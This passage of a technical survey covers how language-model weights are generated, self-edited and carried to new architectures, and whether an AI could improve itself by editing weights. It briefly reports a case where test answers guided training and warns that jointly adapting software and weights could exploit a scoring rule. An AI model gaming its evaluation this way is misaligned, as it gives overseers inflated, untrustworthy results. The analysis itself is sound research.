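| Maths with images (Math-Vision) | 23.0% | 22.7% | 24.3% |

The programming result is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the number of attempts the unmodified model had. The generated LoRA solved 64.1% of problems within ten attempts and 32.7% in one. If the unmodified model had only one attempt, the gain with one attempt each is 0.4 points. On two other tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, the generated LoRAs scored 50.0% and 25.9%, about what would be expected from guessing with two and four options.

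The gain on ARC-Challenge is more convincing. A short fine-tuning run on that dataset reached only 40.7%. A run four times as long scored slightly higher than the generated LoRA but took about 12,000 times as long as generating the LoRA.

Both systems do worse on tasks that are less like their training tasks. Text-to-LoRA scores lower than ordinary LoRAs on complex, unfamiliar tasks. When Liang and colleagues trained their generator on six datasets, it beat the LoRAs it had learned from by 12.1 points on a new dataset. With three training datasets the lead was 0.8 points, and with two the generator did slightly worse than those LoRAs. A generator trained on common-sense questions still scored 45.3% on a separate science dataset, compared with 35.6% for the LoRAs it had learned from.

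*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) found a trade-off between matching an author's style and producing text that judges preferred. A hypernetwork generated a LoRA for each author from a few examples. For authors outside the training data, it recovered close to half of the possible range in style accuracy. A standard LoRA given the examples in its prompt recovered about 79%. But judges preferred the standard LoRA's text only 39.0% of the time, while the hypernetwork lost 1.9 points of preference compared with a model given no examples.

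A few sentences of description, like TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, contain too little information to teach a difficult skill, so whatever a generated LoRA adds must come mostly from the language model's existing abilities or from what the hypernetwork learned in its own training.

### From a document to a LoRA

A document contains far more information than a task description, so a hypernetwork that takes a document as input can add new knowledge to the model. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a 309-million-parameter hypernetwork to do this for Gemma 2 2B. It changes the second feed-forward matrix in each layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.

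The training method is context distillation, in which a model learns to answer without a document as it would answer with the document in its prompt. Write θ for the language model's weights and H(c) for the update that the hypernetwork generates from document c. For a question x and answer y, training minimises

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) ),

where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when it can read the document, and the updated model gives it 0.5 without the document. If there is only one wrong answer, the KL is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Raising the updated model's probability to 0.8 cuts this to about 0.04. The minimum is zero, when the updated model behaves exactly as if it were reading the document. Even perfect training by this method would therefore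 only match putting the document in the prompt, though it would save the cost of rereading it.

On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score that the model gets with the passage in its prompt. The next table compares Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary context distillation on 100 passages. In the first row, the model trains on the test question itself, which would be impossible in normal use.

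| Method | Share of the score with the passage in the prompt | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question | 98.8% | 8.8 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |

Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation on hundreds or thousands of questions would outperform their method but take much longer. The reported times also exclude the hypernetwork's training, which used millions of documents.

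For a long text, the hypernetwork produces a separate update for each chunk and stacks the thin matrices. Multiplying the stacked matrices gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, which is the sum of the chunks' updates. Early methods for editing many facts also summed their updates. In a test of recalling one number hidden in filler text, this worked almost perfectly up to about 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and Gemma's context window holds only about 8,000. Finding one number is an easy case for addition because the filler needs no corrections of its own. On questions that combine several facts from real documents of up to 32,000 tokens, Doc-to-LoRA reached about 86% of the score obtained with the document in the prompt.

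The most unusual result was that Gemma, a text-only model, became able to classify photographs. Charakorn and colleagues used only text to train a version of their update generator that reads a vision-language model's internal vectors. When they then gave the vision-language model photographs, the generated updates let Gemma sort them into ten classes with 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Gemma gained a new capability, but the vision-language model had already recognised the objects.

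Larger hypernetworks may do better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, trained one on six billion tokens and found that performance was still improving as they scaled it up. The hypernetwork's design lets information from later layers affect the updates to earlier ones, as in gradient descent. *vSFT* (2026) describes an agent that uses a hypernetwork to update its weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. It also cites other work that turns code repositories and agent skills into LoRAs.

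### Models that write their own training data

In SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed at MIT, a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. They call this material a self-edit. In the question-answering version, a self-edit is a list of statements that follow from a passage. One round works like this:

1. The model reads 50 passages and writes five self-edits for each.
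2. For each self-edit, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 three times and takes the average accuracy as the self-edit's score.
4. The program fine-tunes the original model to imitate the best self-edit for each passage.

The fourth step is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO first but found it unstable. They ran two rounds of the simpler method with Qwen2.5-7B and tested the result on 200 new passages, fine-tuning on each passage separately or on all of them together.

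| Fine-tuning data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When the model was updated on one passage at a time, accuracy rose by 14.3 points. About half of that gain came from having the model write statements, and the rest from training it to write better ones. SEAL's statements beat GPT-4.1's by 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to mean much with 974 questions, but matching a much larger model is a good result for one with seven billion weights. SEAL needs passages that come with questions and answers, because it has no other way to score a self-edit.

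The second test used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The self-edits contained only settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples. Llama 3.2 1B was trained with reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight others. Fine-tuning with these self-edits led to the right answer in 72.5% of cases (29 of 40), compared with 20% for self-edits written before reinforcement learning. The unmodified model solved none of the puzzles from examples in its prompt.

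The 72.5% was measured on eight puzzles that Zweiger and colleagues selected as ones this small model could solve with the right settings, so it is not a score on ARC as a whole. A fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight. SEAL learned to find workable settings, but it did not find a better way to train than people already had.

Scoring a self-edit is slow because it requires fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model. Each run takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The updates also interfere with one another. When Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight passages in turn, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though the model did not collapse. They had not trained SEAL to preserve earlier knowledge, and suggest penalising lost answers or using AlphaEdit's projection.

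### Letting the model choose how to study

In SEAL's main experiment, people chose the instruction to list implications, and accuracy depended heavily on that choice. Asking instead for several rewrites of the passage gave 49.4% accuracy after at most one round, higher than the main version's accuracy after two. With no instruction, accuracy was 13.8%, far below the unmodified model's.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write this instruction too, along with the fine-tuning settings, and call the combination a template. One version of their system had no memory of earlier templates, while the other could see an archive of the best and worst so far, which started with four templates from SEAL. The table shows accuracy on 200 test passages with Qwen3-8B.

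| Template | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: list implications | 20.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Human: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| Model, without archive | 26.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Model, with archive | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

The model with the archive started with a template whose learning rate was far too high, but it recovered and peaked at 45.1%. It never beat the best human template, and none of its own templates displaced the two best in the archive. It settled on a mixture of those two, which paraphrased the passage and then listed its implications. Without the archive, the model tended to produce unusual methods, such as metaphors and paradoxes, which are unlikely to help with remembering dates and names.

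The proposals also became nearly identical. With the archive, the similarity among the five templates in each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical text. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to imitating only a few winners, which leaves little variety to choose from. They also found that the rewrites got shorter as accuracy fell, and suspect that the model learned to avoid mistakes by leaving out facts. Unlike SEAL, their system did not include the original passage in the training data. Including it might have kept the model from drifting.

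### Rewriting the software and the weights

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including the prompt, the tools and the code that reads the model's answers. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) describes a system that can change both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a record of what the agent did and decides whether to rewrite the software or train the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b, by reinforcement learning with LoRA. In all three tests, it rewrote the software until progress stalled, then began training the model.

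| Task | Start | Best earlier result | Software only | Software and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the criminal charge in Chinese cases (LawBench) | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed up a GPU program (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 1,161 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Remove noise from gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training the weights helped on every task, but the LawBench result has a serious problem because the answers to the test cases also guided the training. The agent writes a program that trains a conventional text classifier to name the charge in each case, and during the weight updates its reward came from running that program on the test cases. Accuracy on new cases could therefore be lower than 70.1%.

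The gain on gene-activity data came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The software-only version never tried this, but anyone could now add them without changing any weights. The faster GPU program also works regardless of which model wrote it. In these tasks, training was a way to search for a good program. The comparison does not give the untrained model an equal number of extra attempts. Hebbar and colleagues argue that the trained model learned design patterns that no prompt could supply. Testing the trained model on different GPU programs would be a good way to check this claim.

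They also warn that because the software and the weights both adapt to the same scoring rule, the two could learn to exploit the rule's weaknesses together and then fail when either one changes.

### Calculating weights or choosing training

Only the hypernetworks calculate weights directly. In SEAL, a model specifies what data a copy of itself is trained on, and sometimes how it is trained, and gradient descent then determines the weights. SIA's supervisor selects a training algorithm for a different model. SEAL and SIA therefore automate fine-tuning rather than edit weights.

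Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's main authors, describes a more direct form of self-editing in his post *Towards Self-Editing Models*. He compares the goal to a Python script that changes its own source file each time it runs. He suggests, among other ideas, that a model could write special tokens that an interpreter turns directly into changes to the model's weights or structure. A hypernetwork already does something similar with ordinary text, but it normally changes another network rather than itself.

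Gains compound only if each updated model produces better updates than the one before it. This happened over two rounds in SEAL, but further rounds brought diminishing returns, and the follow-up's best methods got worse with repetition. Both projects also tested each self-edit on a temporary copy of the model, so what the copy learned about a passage did not help the model write the next self-edit. In SIA, the supervisor that chooses the updates never changes. Hebbar and colleagues propose training it on the outcomes of its own decisions across many tasks, which would let the system improve how it chooses updates.

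## Moving a trained model to a new architecture

The edits described so far mostly kept the network's architecture, meaning its arrangement of layers and operations. If a capable AI found a better architecture, it could reuse much of the trained model instead of repeating the full training run. Researchers have replaced the attention layers in large transformers with quite different ones, using less than 0.01% as much text as the original training. Making the converted model better than the old one usually takes far more training.

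### Growing a network without changing its output

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) enlarges a network by editing its weights without changing its output. It widens a layer by copying a neuron along with its incoming weights, then dividing each outgoing weight between the copies. The table shows this for one neuron and the input (1, 2).

| | Incoming weights | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
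|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| First copy | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Second copy | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

The two copies together match the original neuron on every input. But they would receive the same gradients in later training, so they would stay identical. Adding a little random noise to one copy lets them diverge, although it slightly changes the output.

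The program deepens a network by inserting a layer whose matrix is the identity. This leaves the network's output unchanged if the activation function sets negative entries to zero, because applying that function twice has the same effect as applying it once. It doesn't work for some other functions, such as the logistic sigmoid. Deepening a transformer is easier, because a new layer whose output weights are zero adds nothing to the running total. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) describes LLaMA Pro, a method that inserts copied layers with their output weights set to zero.

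Because the output stays the same, the larger network is at first no more capable than the smaller one. Chen and colleagues started with an image classifier that had about 30% of the usual number of weights in most layers, widened it to the usual size and trained it further. The widened network's final accuracy depended on its new size and matched that of a full-sized network trained from random weights, but it reached that accuracy with less training.

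### Up-scaling and mixtures of experts

Depth up-scaling makes a model deeper without preserving its output. It takes two copies of a model with n layers, removes the last m layers from one and the first m from the other, and stacks what remains into a model with 2(n − m) layers. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) combined this with continued pretraining. *XMainframe* (2024) applied it to a 30-layer coding model with m = 6, so the new model runs layers 1 to 24 and then layers 7 to 30, for a total of 48. As with repeating layers without training, the enlarged model starts out worse than the original, but it recovers quickly with more training. The chat version of SOLAR beat the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, but by then it had undergone continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

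Another way to grow a model is upcycling, which turns it into a mixture of experts. Each feed-forward part is replaced by several, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token and sets how much each contributes. In the simplest version, every expert starts as a copy of the original feed-forward part, so they all produce the same output y. If the router gives two experts shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture outputs 0.7y + 0.3y = y, and the model behaves as before.

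Identical experts are slow to specialise. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes dividing the original neurons among the experts instead. A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so splitting 16,384 neurons into eight groups of 2,048 leaves the total output unchanged. The match is exact only when every expert is active, but the experts differ from the start.

The benefit still depends on how much training follows. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that training a dense model (one without experts) for longer makes it a better starting point, but the experts copied from it then diversify less easily. *SPRI* (2026) compared earlier upcycling methods on translation from English into 15 languages, without large-scale pretraining data. All of them did worse than fine-tuning the dense model.

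### How to replace attention layers

A bigger change is to replace the attention layers. Ordinary attention, also called softmax attention, stores the key and value of every earlier token and weights each value vᵢ in proportion to the exponential of how well its key kᵢ matches the query q. Linear attention uses the product φ(q)ᵀφ(kᵢ) instead, where φ is a function applied to queries and keys. The output is then

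y = φ(q)ᵀS / φ(q)ᵀz, with S = Σ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and z = Σ φ(kᵢ).

The layer can update S and z as each token arrives and then discard the token's key and value. S is a fast-weight matrix like those in DeltaNet. If keys and values have 128 entries each, one head of ordinary attention stores about 33 million numbers for 128,000 tokens, while S has 16,384 entries.

Both kinds of layer use matrices to compute queries, keys and values, so these weights can often move directly. Recurrent layers such as Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV also have parts with no counterpart in attention, such as forget gates. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted models in four steps:

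1. Copy every weight that fits, including the feed-forward layers, and give the new parts standard starting values.
2. Run the original model on text and train each new layer to match the output of the attention layer it will replace, by minimising the squared difference. This takes about 100 million tokens.
3. Remove the old attention layers and train the whole model to match the original's next-token probabilities. This distillation takes another 250 to 700 million tokens.
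4. Fine-tune the model on longer texts, without the original as a teacher, for about 100 million tokens.

When Goldstein and colleagues skipped the second step, the loss stopped improving at a higher value, even with longer training. Starting with random attention weights instead of copies gave worse but still reasonable results, they think because most factual knowledge is in the feed-forward layers. The copies mattered much more in *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024), where the converted model scored 48.0% on MMLU with them and 26.2%, about the same as guessing, without them. That method didn't match layer outputs first, which may explain why the copies mattered more.

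### The cost of conversion

Early conversions needed a lot of data or lost a lot of quality. Wang and colleagues used 20 billion tokens. *LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 40 million by training only the function φ and then a small LoRA. It kept ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. According to Goldstein and colleagues, a LoLCATs model without this window scored slightly below random guessing on MMLU.

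Two later projects kept full attention in some layers. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept it in two layers of a small model and trained on 400 billion tokens. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HALO, a method that keeps full attention in a quarter of the layers and needs 2.3 billion tokens.

The table is based on original training runs of about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The test settings differ, so each score is comparable only with its source model's score. All scores are for MMLU except HALO's, which is an average of common-sense tests.

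| Conversion | Source model | Tokens used | Share of original pretraining | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba in the Llama, half the attention layers kept | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20 billion | about 0.1% | 63.9%, 55.7% |
| LoLCATs, attention kept in a short window | Llama 3.1 8B | 40 million | 0.003% or less | 66.1%, 54.9% |
| RADLADS, no attention kept | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | up to 700 million | under 0.005% | 71.7%, 68.2% |
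| Jet-Nemotron, two full-attention layers kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 400 billion | about 2% | 59.5%, 60.8% |
| HALO, a quarter of the attention layers kept | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.3 billion | under 0.01% | 58.5%, 55.9% |

The methods also work on large models. Zhang and colleagues converted Llama 3.1 405B, and Goldstein and colleagues converted a 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model for less than $2,000. The Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 83.4% to 77.5%.

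### What converted models lose

Average scores can hide a severe loss of long-range recall. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B in two ways, once using HALO and once into a model with only recurrent layers, then tested how often each model could find a short piece of information in a long text.

| Test | Original | HALO | Recurrent layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense tests | 58.5% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
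| Recall from 8,000 tokens | 99.7% | 94.9% | 64.1% |
| Recall from 32,000 tokens | 99.9% | 94.1% | 2.0% |
| Recall from 64,000 tokens | 99.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Recall from 128,000 tokens | 38.6% | 79.9% | 0% |

The two converted models score almost the same on the common-sense tests, which use short questions, but only the model with some attention layers can find details in long texts.

Which layers keep attention also matters. Gu and colleagues found that only two or three layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B were crucial for retrieval. HALO replaces one layer at a time, measures the damage to recall and to common-sense reasoning, and keeps attention in the layers whose replacement hurts recall most relative to reasoning. Spacing the same number of attention layers evenly instead reduced recall at 128,000 tokens from 79.9% to 61.9%. *DASH* (2026) describes a fast automatic search for the best layers to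 convert. The resulting models were better at long-context retrieval than the released Jet-Nemotron models.

Conversion can also harm multi-step reasoning. When Wang and colleagues reduced the share of attention layers in one Llama 3 conversion from a half to a quarter, the model's MMLU score fell by only two points, but its GSM8K score fell from 59.4% to 38.1%. Goldstein and colleagues converted a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B and found that it gained less than the original from writing longer answers. Chen and colleagues warn that conversion on ordinary web text may also weaken the instruction-following and alignment that came from post-training. A converted model might therefore not keep its original goals.

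### Whether converted models beat their source

Even perfect distillation would only match the original model's capability, so the main benefit is efficiency. With a 64,000-token context, for example, Jet-Nemotron-2B generates text about 12 times as fast as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Jet-Nemotron-2B also outscores its source model on most tests, but its results at two stages of training suggest that the new architecture isn't the main reason.

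| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Converted, after 50 billion tokens | Converted, after 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.5% | 58.1% | 60.8% |
| Maths | 38.4% | 34.9% | 49.6% |
| Retrieval | 72.4% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Common sense | 59.4% | 59.5% | 62.0% |

After the first stage, which used distillation, the model performed about as well as its source or slightly worse. The improvement came in the second stage, when Gu and colleagues trained all the weights on another 350 billion tokens, including additional maths and programming data. A fair test of the architecture would require giving the unmodified Qwen2.5 the same training.

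More training doesn't always help, however. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a control experiment that trained an unchanged 1.9-billion-weight model on up to 51 billion more tokens. Its average score on a long-context benchmark was lower than before the extra training at all five points tested. Jet-Nemotron's gains therefore probably depended on the choice of data.

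The clearest gain from a new design is HALO's improved recall from very long texts. At 256,000 tokens, the converted model found the hidden information 74.3% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the original. Much of this gain came from removing the position signal from the remaining attention layers, because such signals often work poorly beyond the lengths seen in training. When Chen and colleagues left the signal in, recall at 128,000 tokens was only 19.7%. A better design can therefore add a useful ability with little training, at least when the old design limited the model.

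Goldstein and colleagues suspect that mechanisms the original model lacked offer little benefit after such a short distillation, because the new model doesn't have time to learn to use them.

### When the new design works differently

Ordinary attention can focus sharply on one token, which is hard for linear attention to copy. Suppose the query matches two earlier keys with scores of 10 and 5. Ordinary attention weights the two tokens in proportion to e¹⁰ and e⁵, so the first token gets 99.3% of the weight. If φ leaves its input unchanged, linear attention weights them in proportion to 10 and 5, so the first token gets only 67%.

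Training φ reduces this problem. In the conversion described in *Attention to Mamba* (2026), the model first learns a linear attention that imitates the original, and the resulting weights then initialize a Mamba layer. The paper also notes that many linear versions still perform noticeably worse than ordinary attention. Some of the gap comes from the new design itself, since fast weights are poor at exact recall even in models trained from scratch.

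Smaller changes to the architecture are easier. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) reports replacing the softmax function in a one-billion-weight model with a related function that gives many tokens exactly zero weight. Without further training, the model's scores dropped but did not collapse. After training on two billion more tokens, 4% of the number used in the original training, its average score was slightly higher than before the replacement.

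Other parts of the network may need to adjust too. Goldstein and colleagues got much worse results when they froze the feed-forward layers during distillation, probably because the new layers use the model's internal vectors differently. A normalisation step common in recurrent models also made training unstable in models with about 14 billion weights or more, so they had to redesign it.

It is less clear whether training from scratch gives a better result than conversion. Chen and colleagues say that distilled hybrids usually do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) uses a budget of three trillion tokens to compare both routes to sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens. The model trained from scratch did best on many maths, image, video and long-context tests, while the converted one stayed closer to the original. But in *FreeSolo*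 (2026), a different sparse design retrieved information well after conversion and poorly when trained from scratch. Some designs may be easier to learn once the model has learned to retrieve information with full attention.

All these conversions keep most of the transformer, including its feed-forward layers and the size of its vectors. A network with no matching parts could still learn from the original's outputs, but Goldstein and colleagues note that early work on distilling into a network with random weights needed very long training. *Net2Net* also tried a more general approach, training a new network to predict the old one's internal activations, and found no real advantage over ordinary training.

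### What developers do

Large developers usually train for a long time after changing the architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about this, so the best evidence comes from companies that release their weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, states that, as far as the company knows, every recent large model mixing ordinary and linear attention was pretrained from scratch.

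Upstage's model has 250 billion weights and uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers. The company copied 5.7 billion of those weights (2.3%) from the previous model, then trained on about 12 trillion tokens. In a test on a slightly smaller version, copying reduced the training needed to reach the same loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. That saving of 8.9 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the full model's training.

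Few of the weights that Upstage had to train from random values are in the attention layers. About 242 billion are in the experts, whose number grew from 128 to 320 per layer, so the old and new experts don't match one to one. Upstage also wanted to use better training data. Its new architecture learns faster, too. In a test with a ten-billion-weight model trained from scratch, it reached a given MMLU score with 210 billion tokens instead of 671 billion. A developer that plans to train on trillions of tokens anyway has less reason to preserve the old weights.

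Ant Group kept more of its earlier work when it changed the architecture of its trillion-weight Ling model. The model was originally trained on at least 20 trillion tokens, according to inclusionAI's *Ling 1T*. The model card *Ling 2.5 1T* describes a switch to a mixture of linear and ordinary attention, followed by training on nine trillion more tokens. That is at most 45% of the original amount, and the switch alone may have needed much less, because the extra training also added knowledge, agent skills and a longer context.

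### Full retraining and some training

A trained model can be moved to a new architecture without full retraining if the new architecture can reuse most of the old model's parts. Conversions that use less than 0.01% of the original data keep most of a model's measured ability, although long-range recall may depend on keeping some attention layers. Full retraining is still the likely choice when the new model is much larger or has few parts that match the old one.

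Some training is almost always necessary. Net2Net's exact edits avoid it only because they leave the network's abilities unchanged, and *ET* (2026) notes that attention conversions usually need distillation or fine-tuning to recover performance. Better calculations can improve the starting point. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), for example, describes how to set the new layers' parameters from measurements of the original attention before training begins. Broad improvements have required much more training than conversion itself, using about 2% of the original training data for Jet-Nemotron and up to 45% for Ling.

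## The argument that scale and training always beat hand design

In the cases so far, most of the broad gains came from training, either of the edited model or of another model whose weights the edit reused. If a well-known argument in AI research is right, better editing tools wouldn't change this. The argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will make large gains by working out weights from an understanding of the network. It is much weaker against edits that a program finds by search, and against using that understanding to guide training.

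### Sutton's lesson

The argument starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers, he argues, tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a system. But within a few years they have far more computation, and methods that can use it overtake those built on expert knowledge.

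He gives four examples. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

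Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. His lesson therefore covers more than training, and he notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so developers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents and leave the discovering to them.

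Sutton says in the essay that building in knowledge by hand always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.

### Extending the lesson to weight edits

Sutton doesn't discuss editing the weights of a trained network. To apply his lesson to it, the argument needs three premises:

1. Methods that exploit more computation beat methods that build in a designer's understanding.
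2. Editing weights by insight builds in a designer's understanding.
3. An AI that edits weights would have the same disadvantage as a human designer.

If all three are true, large gains in capability will come from training.

### How far computation wins

Later research mostly supports Sutton's reading of history. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference, which found that the field had followed the lesson closely. It also cites a comparison of reinforcement learning methods, in which general techniques for keeping gradient-based training stable clearly outperformed those designed for reinforcement learning.

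However, people designed those general learning methods too, and the methods have done very well. They also designed convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image and is one of the few ideas that Sutton says modern vision systems keep. The approaches that lost built in knowledge of a particular subject.

Hand-designed systems can also perform best for years at a time. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* describes a cycle in which researchers make architectures increasingly complex, until a simpler and more general one replaces them and leaves more of the optimisation to computers. The transformer did this in language processing. An AI with only weeks to improve might gain more from careful edits than from waiting for more computation.

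Scaling also takes a lot of computation. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* points out that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's loss and the resources used to train it, show strongly diminishing returns. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training computation. Halving that part would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. An edit that lowered it by only 5% would match the gain from multiplying the computation by 2.8. So even if scale wins in the long run, an edit that improves a large model modestly could be valuable.

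### Edits that come from search

Some weight edits depend heavily on a designer's understanding, but others hardly use it.

| Edit | What the designer supplies | What computation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written circuit | The whole algorithm | Tests of the result |
| ROME | The new fact and a theory of how the layer stores facts | The target vector, found by gradient descent |
| Evolutionary merging | The choice of parent models | The mixing settings and the parents' training |
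| Random noise (RandOpt) | The size of the noise and the test problems | Thousands of trials |
| Hypernetwork | The training tasks | The rule that turns an input into weights |

Only the hand-written circuit closely matches what Sutton warns against. An AI that tries thousands of edits and keeps the best is using search, one of the two methods he recommends.

A search that makes small numerical changes to a model's weights over thousands of rounds is a less efficient form of training. Its real competitor is gradient descent. Calculating the gradient for every weight at once takes about as much computation as running the model three times on the same text. Testing a small change to each weight separately would take one run per weight, or seven billion runs for a model with seven billion weights.

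But the gradient predicts only the effect of small changes. It can't predict what would happen if two layers swapped places, and following it may never lead to solutions like the 36-parameter adder, whose designer doubted that training could find it. Searching for edits makes the most sense for large or discrete changes like these. Search also works when good changes are common, as they seem to be near the weights of large pretrained models.

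### Whether an AI would be a better designer

Sutton's essay is about human researchers, and his two reasons for the lesson apply differently to an AI. One reason is that people's understanding doesn't grow as computation gets cheaper. An AI's understanding can, because a developer can run more copies of it or let each copy think for longer. The programmer George Hotz makes a similar point in *where the bitter lesson ends* (2024). He thinks human engineers should stop building their own concepts into AI systems, for example by writing special code for traffic cones in a self-driving car. But he expects that once people have built machines that are better engineers than they are, those machines will do the engineering.

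The other reason is that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, which would be a problem for any designer. A more capable AI could handle more complexity, but its own network might also be larger and harder to understand. How well it could edit that network would depend on how accurately it could predict the effects of a change.

In an online debate about self-improvement in deep learning, one participant expected AIs to become good at editing weights directly, just as they had learned to predict how proteins fold. AIs could then create circuits that add particular reasoning skills. Another participant replied that getting the information in a gradient update requires computing the gradient or something equivalent, which in turn requires feedback on how the network performs, and that predicting the right update without this feedback seemed fanciful. A counterargument was that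 predicting a protein's shape without simulating the physics sounds just as fanciful. Someone else accepted that predicting edits might be possible, but doubted that it would take less computation than fine-tuning the model or giving it tools.

The protein comparison gives some support to both sides. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating folding step by step, but it learned to do so from a large collection of structures that laboratories had measured. An AI that predicted edits would probably need a similar collection of edits and their measured effects. Hypernetworks already predict edits in a limited way. Doc-to-LoRA produces an update in a fraction of a second without calculating a gradient for the new document, but it learned to do so from gradients on millions of earlier documents. So an update doesn't always need its own gradient computation, but the information behind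 it still comes from feedback on performance.

Learning to predict edits saves computation only if the predictor is used enough. If training it takes as much computation as a million fine-tuning runs, it has to replace about a million runs before it saves any. Proteins also all follow the same laws of physics, whereas every large edit changes the network that the predictor has to model, so a predictor trained on one version might do worse on the next.

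### Tuning millions of small circuits

A more modest hope is that an AI could improve a network one small circuit at a time. Human researchers can spend months on a single circuit, but an AI could run many copies of itself to work through millions cheaply. Each improvement might be tiny, but together they might add up to a lot. Rivadeneira Quintero's work shows that AI agents can already write correct circuits for narrow tasks.

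Such small improvements would be difficult to measure. Suppose a better circuit raises a model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. On a test of 100,000 questions, the edit might correct 55 wrong answers and make 45 right answers wrong. The net gain of ten answers is no larger than the typical random variation. Testing a million circuits this way would take 100 billion answers, and most of the results would still be unclear.

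The AI could avoid this by testing each circuit separately, but only if it knew what the circuit should compute. A program can easily check addition, but it is much harder to check a circuit that helps judge whether an argument is convincing. A million changes that are harmless individually can also damage a model when combined, which could undo the gains. The approach therefore seems most promising for the parts of a network that do something precise and easy to check.

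### Using interpretability to guide training

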